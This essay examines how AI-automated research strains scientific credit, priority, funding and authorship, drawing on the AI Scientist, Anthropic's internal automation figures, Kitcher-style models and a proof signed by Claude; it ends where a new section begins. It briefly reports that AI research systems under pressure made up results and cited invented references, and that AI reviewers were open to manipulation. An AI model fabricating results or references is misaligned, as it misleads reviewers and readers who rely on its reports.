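# How automated research affects scientific credit, funding and epistemic authority

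## How science distributes credit, money and trust, and what AI now does in research

Researchers receive credit for results and money and equipment for further work, and some acquire the authority to say what counts as knowledge. Other researchers make most of these decisions by citing papers, refereeing them and sitting on committees. This system developed when a publishable result took a trained person months or years, and much of it implicitly relied on that effort, because a finished paper was decent evidence that somebody competent had done the work.

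*Automated research* means research in which AI systems carry out steps that used to need a trained researcher. In some fields, these systems can now turn a one-line topic into a complete paper in less than a day. This might unsettle the way scientists get credit, money and trust, each of which helps a scientist gain the others over an ordinary career.

### The cycle of credibility

Nadia Brandt, an invented biologist, finishes her doctorate with one solid result, an explanation of how a soil bacterium breaks down a common pesticide. She posts the manuscript online as a preprint, a version anyone can read before it has been refereed, and then sends it to a journal. An editor who thinks it deserves a closer look sends it to two or three referees, researchers in the same field who are usually unpaid and anonymous. They advise the editor to accept it, ask for changes or reject it. If Brandt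 worked in computer science, she would more likely send the paper to a conference, which referees submissions in one batch, publishes the ones it accepts and gives their authors a slot to present them.

The paper comes out, other groups use the result and cite it, and an institute offers Brandt a job. She then applies for a grant from a funding agency, which asks a panel of researchers to rank the applications and recommend which to fund. The panel reads her plan but also examines her record closely, since anyone can promise a good experiment. The grant pays for an instrument and two doctoral students, who produce data for papers that support her next application.

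The philosopher Bruno Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described this loop in the 1970s and called it the cycle of credibility. Latour had spent nearly two years among endocrinologists at the Salk Institute in San Diego. The scientists talked about their careers much as investors talk about a portfolio, discussing which field was getting crowded and which instrument would lead to enough papers to justify the investment.

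Latour and Woolgar thought recognition was a fairly small part of the cycle through which scientists gain credit and resources, rather than the thing scientists chase. One of their subjects had worked for ten years, drew fewer than eight citations a year and had won no awards. Yet he was getting better and better offers of space, technicians and money from Germany, because he had shown that he could produce reliable data on a subject in demand there. He had built up credibility, meaning other people's expectation that his next result would hold. The offers were made in anticipation of future work, and he stood to lose his standing if nothing came of them.

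This is a study of one rich laboratory half a century ago, where a recent quarrel over credit had probably made people talk about the subject more than usual. But it explains why scientists read each other's work, which a story about prizes leaves out. They need each other's results as raw material. A doctor who hears of a substance that removes the noise from an experiment will rush to try it, whether or not they admire the discoverer. Scientists also care whose results they use, because a wrong result harms the work they build on it.

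Scientists use data to write papers, papers to get jobs, and their jobs and records to win grants. At each step of this loop, somebody has to judge work that they don't have time to check in full. So they rely on quality signals, which are observable features such as polished prose or a long list of completed experiments. These signals are informative because someone doing weak work could not easily produce them.

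### Credit, resources and authority

*Scientific credit* is recognition by other researchers that a person or group made a contribution, which can help them get jobs, grants and prizes. By convention, nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. *Resource allocation* is the distribution of salaries, grants, laboratory space, instrument time and, increasingly, computing for research. Someone has *epistemic authority* when other people accept their word as a reason to believe a claim without checking it.

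In Brandt's career all three rise together, so they are easy to mistake for a single thing called success. They come apart readily enough:

- An anonymous referee has authority over a paper and gets no credit for it. If the referee tells the editor that the method is sound, the editor believes it, and so in effect do thousands of readers who will never learn the referee's name.
- A technician may run every assay behind a paper and draw a salary from the grant, while the credit goes to the people whose names head the article.
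- A young scientist with a large starting grant has the resources for a project long before there is any result to take credit for.
- A celebrated chemist who offers opinions on vaccines keeps all the credit for the chemistry. On vaccines the chemist has no more claim to belief than any other well-read person.

An AI system could affect one of these without affecting the others. A result might be correct and widely used even though nobody can agree on whom to credit for it. Or a group with huge computing resources might publish a large number of findings that other scientists don't believe until someone has checked them.

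### Three grades of automated research

"AI did the research" can describe very different amounts of work. A rough scale has three grades:

1. AI helps with a step. A person runs the project and hands over bounded jobs, such as a literature search, a block of code or the English of a paragraph.
2. AI runs a project that a person directs. The person chooses the question and steps in when a line of work looks bad, while the AI system writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the text.
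3. AI starts from a topic alone.

The best-known example of the third grade is the AI Scientist, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and colleagues presented in *Nature* in March 2026. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, the team gives the system only a general direction, such as "find something interesting about how AI learns". The system searches the literature, generates hypotheses and discards those that are not new. Other modules plan and run the experiments, analyse and plot the data, and write the paper, and a final module reviews the draft for flaws. General-purpose language models made by Anthropic and OpenAI do the reasoning, and Clune's team built the pipeline that connects them.

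To find out whether the papers could pass peer review, the team submitted three of them, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers accepted one, and the team withdrew the papers afterwards.

One acceptance out of three is less impressive than it sounds, because the workshop accepts about 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would average about two acceptances. But three papers is a tiny sample, and ordinary ones would do this badly by chance about one time in five. Clune called the papers "okay but not great", and their faults included invented references, duplicated figures and methods that lacked rigour. Nobody involved seems to have thought the accepted paper was important science.

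Scientific American reports Clune's estimate that an AI-generated paper costs about $140 and takes about 15 hours, while a graduate student might need a semester to get a first workshop paper accepted. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, puts the AI Scientist's cost at roughly $15 a paper, a figure that dates from the system's first version in 2024. The difference between the two estimates hardly matters for the economics of publishing.

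Whether this counts as autonomous research depends on whether one measures what people put in at the start or how much they must check at the end. The three grades above use the first measure, which puts the AI Scientist at the top. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, grades systems by who has to check their output, using five levels from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (AI carries research from start to finish with no person needed for routine work). It places the AI Scientist at L2, the middle level, because people must still establish whether its results are valid, new and reproducible. However many steps a system automates, it reaches L3 only when it can produce credible work without routine human checking, and the survey found no mature example.

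Both measures are useful. The AI Scientist scores high on the first and middling on the second, and this combination causes most of the trouble. When a system takes almost no human effort to start but its output takes a lot of human effort to verify, work shifts from the author to the reader.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI has improved quickly at the parts of research that a computer can check. One benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. AI's judgement has also improved. Anthropic compared the next steps chosen by its model Claude and by human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice compared favourably 51% of the time in November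 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Kong and colleagues found that in mid-2026, AI systems under pressure to deliver still made up results, missed hidden errors and judged novelty poorly, and that fully automated ones did not yet consistently meet the standard of major conferences. Some of these findings are probably already out of date, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The differences between fields will probably last longer. *AutoResearch AI* points out that automation has gone furthest in fields such as computing and mathematics, where a machine can easily rerun and verify the work. Checking results takes longer in biology, where researchers like Brandt still have to wait for bacteria to grow.

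AI companies' own laboratories are probably the most automated research organisations anywhere. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways for the public to track how much AI research is done by AI. It reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human oversight (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping to build the next*, 2026). For single tasks, this is close to the second grade above. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. The share it led had been about 1% in February or March (reports differ on the month).

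IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The exact figure deserves some caution because Anthropic relied on its own models and records to assess Claude's work. But if the grader stayed the same, generous grading alone could not explain the jump from 1%.

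A partial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up coming from AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. An outsider who believes the estimate is therefore relying mostly on METR's epistemic authority.

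### Four ways cheap production could change the loop

If Brandt's competitors could get a presentable paper for the price of a dinner, the most obvious effect would be more papers. Kong and colleagues describe a system called FARS that ran continuously for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, one every 2.3 hours. The number of journals, jobs and grants does not grow at that rate, so each paper would have less chance of being published and would do less to help its author get a job or grant.

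Papers would also become a weaker signal of the work behind them. A hiring committee could once infer from the existence of a paper like Brandt's that someone had done months of competent work. AI systems can now produce fluent text around unsupported claims, and code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. This hurts honest researchers too, because even if Brandt did every experiment by hand, her paper no longer proves it.

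Checking papers becomes more laborious, at least relative to writing them. If three referees spend four hours each on a paper, FARS's 100 papers require 1,200 hours of expert reading, more than five times as long as the system took to produce them. AI might help with the checking, and it already does where a computer can rerun the whole analysis. Much depends on whether the effort needed for checking falls as quickly as the effort needed for production. Kong and colleagues found that it had not done so up to June 2026, and that AI reviewers in particular tended to be lenient and open to manipulation.

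Finally, access to these tools is unequal. Almost any university can afford the simple systems, at $15 or $140 a paper, and they may help people who could never afford an assistant. Far fewer could run systems at the largest scale. FARS used 11.4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) in its nine and a half days. According to KSL, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Brandt, by comparison, has two doctoral students. If results come to depend on how many agents a laboratory can run, the money she wins in one round of the cycle will matter even more for what she can discover in the next.

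## Credit for discoveries and the rule that rewards being first

Suppose a rival group posts the same explanation of the pesticide-eating bacterium two weeks before Nadia Brandt posts hers. Her experiments are still just as good, and nobody thinks she copied. But under the *priority rule*, the convention of crediting whoever makes a discovery public first, she has lost most of what she hoped to gain from several years of work.

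This seems harsh on her. The usual defence is that the rule helps science as a whole, because it gets researchers to publish quickly and spread out over different approaches. These benefits depend on how hard results are to produce and who can produce them, both of which AI is changing.

### Credit as payment for publishing

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1957 that scientists own very little of what they discover. Anyone can use a published theorem, for example. Merton wrote that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one": recognition by others of the scientist's part in the result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) opens with this passage.

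Economists later described the arrangement as a trade of disclosure for credit. Dasgupta and David examined how a reward based on reputation fits with the norm that scientists disclose what they find, in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Once a result is public, anyone can use it without depleting it, so its discoverer can't easily charge for it. Companies handle this with secrecy or patents. Scientists are rewarded with credit, which they can get only by publishing, and publishing makes the result available to everyone else. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat the rule of priority as an incentive scheme for disclosure.

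Scientists need little policing to share their results in exchange for credit. Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that scientists who care only about credit will in many cases share their results. But scientists get credit for finished results, and until a result is finished they have good reason to keep quiet. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, 80% said they rarely if ever circulated findings before a journal published them.

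### How much being first is worth

Scientists tend to talk as if finishing second were worth nothing. Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public store of molecular structures. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the bank keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore use the deposit dates to identify races in which two teams had independently finished the same structure, and they found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017.

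The papers that came second received 21% fewer citations than the first, or 44% of the pair's total, which is far from winner-take-all. Biologists in the survey expected a penalty of 59%. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the estimate from the data was about 3%. Because people respond to the incentives they expect, this exaggerated fear may influence behaviour more than the true penalty does.

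It's unclear how far this applies to other fields. A second proof of a theorem may add less than a second measurement of a protein, which is useful as a check on the first. Citations to a single paper also miss some of the damage, because scientists who lost a race received fewer citations to their later work too, by 34% for newcomers and 16% for veterans.

Credit also depends on reputation. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to describe how scientists who already have recognition tend to receive more of it. He named the effect after a line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who have, and suggested that a similar process concentrates resources and talent.

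Hill and Stein saw the Matthew effect in the races they studied. When a well-known laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, the winner got 65% of the citations to the two papers. When the unknown laboratory won, it got only 46%. Strevens (2006), in *The role of the Matthew effect in science*, defends an explanation on which the effect allocates credit fairly. One reason it might be fair is that a trusted name makes other people more willing to use a result, which is itself a contribution.

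Hill and Stein's explanation is that readers have limited attention and use reputation to decide which papers deserve it. If that's right, making papers easier to produce will probably strengthen the Matthew effect, since readers will have more papers to choose from and no more time to read them.

### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Credit also affects which methods researchers choose. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which looks promising, or build toy models and guess, which looks less promising. If every chemist sensibly picks crystallography, nobody tries the other method, and the whole community fails if crystallography does.

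Kitcher gave each method a return function, the chance that it delivers the answer when *n* people work on it. In the simplest case this is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring the method towards that ceiling. Early recruits add a lot and later ones add less. With *N* people in total, and assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, the community does best by putting

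n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people on the better method and the rest on the worse one. Unless *kN* is small or the worse method is nearly hopeless, somebody should be working on the worse method.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of it. A chemist's prospects are then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As a method gets crowded, chemists start to do better by leaving. When *k* is large enough, they stop moving at roughly

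n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods have ceilings of 60% and 30%, and *k* = 0.1. If all the chemists use the better method, the chance of finding the structure is 60%. The ideal split puts about 53 of them on the better method and raises the chance to 89.4%. Chemists chasing the prize end up split about 67 to 33, which gives nearly 89%, so they get almost the full benefit of good coordination without trying to coordinate.

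Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why runners-up get so little. Once somebody has found the structure, finding it again usually adds little benefit for society. Strevens argues that the priority rule allocates researchers especially well in this situation.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) spells out. The model assumes that scientists respond rationally to rewards and choose from a fixed set of projects, and that they know each project's chance of success for any number of workers and what everyone else is working on.

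Muldoon and Weisberg dropped the assumption that scientists know what others are doing. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain distance. When that distance fell to about half of what was needed to see everyone, most of the scientists chose the easier project. At somewhat under a third, nobody worked on the harder one. The simulation doesn't directly test the priority rule, because its scientists earned rewards in proportion to what they added, but Kitcher's prize-seekers also rely on knowing what others have chosen.

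Other critics question whether the discoveries are real. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, but that the rule discourages scientists from trying to replicate them.

AI could improve or worsen how researchers divide themselves among approaches. Brandt can find out roughly what rival laboratories are doing by going to conferences, but she can't see what an AI company is running on its own machines, so she may spend years on an approach that its agents have already covered. But AI could also help with methods that only produce results once enough people work on them, which no researcher wants to be the first to try. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who could move a whole group at once, and someone with a few hundred agents could do the same without having to persuade anyone.

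### Ten groups and an AI run

If ten independent groups each have a 10% chance of solving a problem this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With nine groups it would be about 61%, so the tenth adds about 3.9 percentage points.

Then a company adds an AI run with a 60% chance of success, independent of the groups' chances. A group now makes a difference only if the AI run fails, which happens 40% of the time, so its contribution falls to about 1.5 points. Suppose also that the run takes only days, so it finishes first whenever it succeeds.

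| | Ten groups | Ten groups and the AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone solves the problem | 65% | 86% |
| What one group adds | 3.9 points | 1.5 points |
| One group's chance of being first | 6.5% | 2.6% |

A group's chance of being first falls along with its contribution, which is roughly what defenders of the priority rule would want. Researchers then have less reason to stay on the problem, and some will leave for one where they are more useful.

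The company's run raises the chance of a solution by 21 percentage points, but the company gets the credit 60% of the time. In about two-thirds of the cases where it gets the credit, one of the groups would have solved the problem within the year anyway, so the rule mostly rewards the company for speed. That's reasonable if the solution is a drug that people need now, but much less so if it's a lemma that could have waited until later in the year.

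The incentives also depend on how fast the AI run is. If it were no quicker than the groups, and every successful team were equally likely to finish first, each group would still have a 4.9% chance of the credit while adding only 1.5 points. The prospect of credit would then keep too many people working on a problem where they added little. In a deliberately crude model in *Scientific Collaboration*, small differences in efficiency lead to large differences in success under the priority rule. A laboratory with a slightly better AI system might therefore win much more often.

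Real groups' chances are rarely independent. Suppose half of these problems are ripe, so that each group has a 20% chance of solving any one of them, and no group can solve the other half. Each group's average chance is still 10%, but the tenth group now adds only about 1.3 points, because the groups tend to solve the same problems. An AI run could reach its 60% by solving every ripe problem and a fifth of the others, and the groups would then add nothing.

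Groups' results can also be negatively correlated. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches works and each group tries a different one. Each group then adds ten percentage points to the chance that someone succeeds. An AI run that covers six of the approaches makes six groups redundant, but the other four still add ten points each. In this case, people contribute most by trying approaches the AI isn't covering, if they can find out which those are.

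Widespread use of similar AI systems probably makes research groups' errors more correlated. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite a study of leading models from four companies, which found pairwise correlations above 0.8 between the models' errors in chemistry and physics. If ten groups all rely on such models, they should count as fewer than ten independent attempts.

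### When anyone could have produced the result

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe giving groups of AI agents a topic and telling them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. In their view, being recognised for a result is worth less once any paying user of the same AI system could have got it. One could turn this into an argument that credit has lost its function:

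1. Credit is useful because it gets people to do valuable things that they wouldn't otherwise do.
2. It can only have this effect if the result depended on the person who receives the credit.
3. A result that anyone with a subscription could have produced didn't depend on any particular person.
4. So credit for such results is useless.

Credit changes what people do, though not always for the better. Hill and Stein's related work suggests that competition to publish first makes scientists rush and lowers the quality of their research. Credit also helps other researchers judge whose next result is likely to hold up, which could remain valuable even if nobody needed an incentive to do research.

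The weakest step is the claim that credit works only when the result depended on the person who gets it. In each of Hill and Stein's races, the winner was replaceable because another team had already finished the same structure. Charles Darwin was replaceable too, since Alfred Russel Wallace had also arrived at natural selection. Credit could still motivate these researchers, because each had to do years of uncertain work before knowing who would be first. It compensates people for their effort, expense and risk, which they can deserve even if someone else would have made the same discovery. The real threat to credit is therefore that a result might take only an afternoon and twenty dollars, in which case a brief thank-you would probably be enough to get someone to produce it.

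"Anyone with a subscription" is accurate for only some results. Some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's results came from a model that had been public for almost two months. But in August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training used an unreleased version of Claude, asking it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, and obtained a major partial result. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow used an internal model and about ten thousand agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for a run of that size. Prices fall quickly, so everyone may eventually be able to obtain a result like this, but that wasn't possible when OpenAI got the credit.

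A subscription also provides only candidate results, which researchers still have to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks. Someone who can tell which of a hundred plausible drafts is correct has contributed something that the other subscribers haven't. A subscription doesn't do laboratory work either, such as growing Brandt's bacteria.

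The argument is therefore strongest for routine theoretical results that a public model can find and a computer can check, and credit for producing these should probably shrink.

Perhaps whoever chose the problem still deserves credit. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. Gusev and Bernal Neira are less confident that this will last. Their prompts named only a topic, a field or a researcher's interests, and the agents picked the problems themselves. Reviewers still have to judge, among other things, whether the agents picked well.

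How much credit a researcher deserves for choosing a question depends on what the choice involved. Asking an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes no special insight, because mathematicians have agreed for more than a century that it is important. Noticing that a neglected soil bacterium might explain why a pesticide disappears from some fields and not others takes years of familiarity with soil. A reasonable test is whether other people with the same tools would have asked the same question. The consequences of a wrong choice matter too. If Brandt can run only one project, choosing it well is a large part of her contribution, but if she can run agents on two hundred questions and keep whatever works, choosing the questions is a very small part.

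### A cancer cure from a one-line prompt

Gusev and Bernal Neira imagine that someone types "make progress on curing cancer" and lets agents run for three years. Self-driving laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that an algorithm selects, do the physical work, and the agents find a cure. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that this is plainly a win for the world and that few people outside research would ask who typed the prompt.

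A cure that an AI finds from a lazy prompt is surely no less valuable to patients, but the value of crediting someone for it depends on what the credit gets people to do next. Making the person who typed the prompt famous would mostly encourage others to type the same thing about Alzheimer's disease. The case for a reward would be stronger if that person had risked their own savings on three years of laboratory time, though money might be a better reward than scientific standing.

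Other people have stronger claims to credit. The agents would have read decades of trial reports and tumour studies, and future agents will need new ones. Crediting the people who collect that evidence could lead to more of it, as could crediting whoever discovers that the cure damages the heart. Credit looks dispensable in the thought experiment partly because it begins after those trials and studies are done, many of them by people who hoped for recognition.

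Credit also helps institutions predict what someone will do next. Castellacci and colleagues point out that judging a result and allocating credit for it are different tasks, and that universities do both when they hire or promote. If someone prompted an AI system to find a cure for a cancer and it succeeded, a university would learn almost nothing about how well that person could run a cancer laboratory.

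Gusev and Bernal Neira would judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, and by how much they have been checked, regardless of who or what produced them. This seems right for deciding which results to use, but it leaves open how to reward the people research still needs. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that something would have to replace credit as the basis for hiring, promotion and grants.

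### Puzzle, ribbon and gold

Credit is only one of scientists' motives. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish the puzzle (the satisfaction of solving a problem), the ribbon (recognition) and the gold (money). Stephan and Levin (1996) make much the same division and also describe what each motive contributes to the economy. Wanting to be first, for example, encourages scientists to share information quickly.

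The pleasure of solving a puzzle doesn't give scientists a reason to publish the solution. Henry Cavendish, a rich and famously shy eighteenth-century physicist, left much of his work on electricity in his notebooks, and James Clerk Maxwell published it about a century later. If curiosity were scientists' only motive, many discoveries might go unpublished.

AI affects all three motives. Recognition is worth less if the result was easy to get, and money in research has tended to follow recognition. A puzzle may also lose some of its appeal once a machine has solved it. People still play chess enthusiastically even though computers have beaten the best players for decades, which suggests that interest can survive. But scientists, unlike chess players, receive public money because their results are needed. If machines can supply those results, many people could stay curious about science without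 being employed in it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira say they don't know whether people will still do the hard work of understanding a field when these motives weaken. Stephan and Levin note that researchers generally consider the psychological rewards insufficient to keep scientists working, but they were writing when science took years of drudgery. If AI takes over the drudgery, curiosity might do more to keep scientists working than it used to.

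### Ideas that arrive without a citation

AI can also obscure who first had an idea. A language model learns patterns from many documents without keeping citations to them. Castellacci and colleagues warn that researchers who use its output may therefore publish other people's ideas without credit. Suppose Brandt asks a model why her bacterium stops working in cold soil, and it suggests a mechanism that a Finnish agronomist proposed in 1994. Brandt, who has never heard of the agronomist, confirms the idea in tests and publishes it as her own.

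People have always absorbed ideas and forgotten where they came from. Brandt might remember a conversation or find an old note, and a colleague could ask her what she had been reading, but the model's suggestion comes with no such history.

The origin of an idea can be hard to settle even when the people involved can give their own accounts. The day before OpenAI announced its result on fluid flow, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted closely related results, obtained with the help of AI systems. Their work built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after word of his and Alpöge's progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent.

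Castellacci and colleagues expect lost attribution to weaken the incentive for original work. In standard economic models of growth, researchers do original work partly because they keep some of the return. If somebody else is likely to get the credit for a new idea, recombining old ones becomes more attractive. This prediction comes from theory, and the size of the effect is unknown. The agronomist might never have received much credit anyway, and might be glad that someone finally tested the mechanism.

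Better searching could repair some of the damage. Brandt could have an agent look for earlier versions of the idea before she publishes, and Gusev and Bernal Neira want results to come with a record of such a search. But if the agronomist's paper is behind a paywall the agent can't get past, the agent won't find it, and Brandt will claim priority in good faith.

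## Authorship: contribution, responsibility and AI systems

When Brandt puts her name on her paper, she claims to have done the work, or a good part of it, and promises to answer for it. If a group in another country can't get the bacterium to break down the pesticide, they will write to her, and she will have to go back to her notebooks.

For a long time there was little need to separate contribution from responsibility in authorship, since whoever had done the work was usually the best person to ask about it. Now an AI system can do most of the work on a paper but can't take responsibility for it, so the person who takes responsibility may have done little of the work.

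### What authors sign up to

The best-known definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
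2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Contributors who don't meet the ICMJE criteria for authorship go in the acknowledgements. Raising the money, running the department or correcting the English isn't enough to make someone an author. ICMJE also tries to stop senior researchers from using the criteria to deny others authorship, so anyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to work on the draft and approve it.

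Because an author list doesn't show who did what, many journals also print a statement of contributions. These statements usually use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. An AI system could already do much of the work in at least half of these roles, but none of them covers taking responsibility for the paper afterwards.

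ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. It says journals shouldn't list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be "responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The people who submit a paper are responsible for everything in it, including whatever an AI system produced. They must describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, this description goes in the acknowledgements if AI helped with the writing, and in the methods if it collected data, analysed them or made the figures. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

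The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took much the same position in February 2023. COPE added that an AI tool isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

### The argument from accountability

ICMJE and COPE both rely on a short argument:

1. Every author must be accountable for the paper.
2. An AI system can't be accountable.
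3. So an AI system can't be an author.

The conclusion follows, but journals have not applied the first premise very strictly to people. In 2015, the two largest collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. The names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. Most of these people had helped to build or run a detector, and surely none could have explained every part of the measurement. ICMJE wants each named member of a large group to meet all four criteria and to have full confidence in the others' work, but a particle physicist's confidence is mostly in the collaboration's internal review.

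Journals also publish papers by people who died before submission and so can't approve a final version or answer letters. In practice, editors seem to need somebody to be accountable for each part of a paper. This requirement would rule out a paper by an AI system alone, but would allow Claude as Brandt's co-author if Brandt agreed to answer for Claude's part as well as her own.

There is still a good reason to leave Claude off the author list. Because Claude can't be punished, it would be a convenient co-author for Brandt to blame if the statistics turned out to be wrong. As the sole author, she has to check the statistics or take the consequences.

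An accountable person can explain the work and stands to lose something if it is wrong, so whether an AI system can be accountable depends on which of these is meant. AI systems can do some of the explaining. After Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) linked to Claude's own account of how it reached the result, and three days later to a version of the paper that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer.

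But Claude has nothing to lose from a mistake in a paper it wrote. It has no job or future grant applications at risk, and Anthropic may retire the model before anyone finds the mistake. Anthropic, however, can lose customers and its reputation. The second premise is therefore true of today's AI systems considered alone, but less obviously true of an AI system backed by a company.

### A paper signed by Claude

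On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains for a general audience. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line into itself, which lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

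According to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The paper also credits a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a more modest question, which Claude had read on 5 November while working on the proof. OpenAI's construction keeps blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude's couples copies of the same block through small perturbations. This is a better record of where an idea came from than most human authors could give, and much better than the one Brandt got when a model gave her the Finnish agronomist's mechanism.

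Under ICMJE's criteria, the paper may not have an author. Claude made the contribution but can't be accountable for it. The researchers could be accountable, but it's doubtful whether reading and confirming someone else's argument is a substantial contribution, since referees do that too. No journal's rules applied, though, because Anthropic posted the paper on a code-sharing site. If the researchers had signed it, the byline would have looked normal but misled readers about who found the proof. It would have been more informative to name Claude as the source of the argument and two or three people as vouching for it.

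Someone may still need to vouch for this proof, even though a computer has checked it. The paper comes with a version in Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside replay in which three separate checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not a broader class of spaces, for which mathematicians found counterexamples in the 1980s.

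This leaves people with the smaller job of checking that the theorem in Lean is the same as the theorem in the paper, which no machine does. Anthropic lists the differences in a separate document. For example, the two versions obtain the operator as a limit in different senses, and a final estimate has an extra factor of two in the Lean version. Somebody has to decide whether such differences matter, and correct the list if it's incomplete.

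An earlier attempt at the same problem shows what an accountable author can do. In January 2013, the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced at a congress in Santiago de Compostela that they had proved the opposite answer. Within days, someone found a gap in the argument. Gallardo and Cowen couldn't close it, so they withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published what could be saved, including an idea that turned out to be valuable. Anthropic could withdraw a paper too, but no named person's reputation depends on this one, and Claude can't promise to be more careful next time.

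### The prompt and the professor

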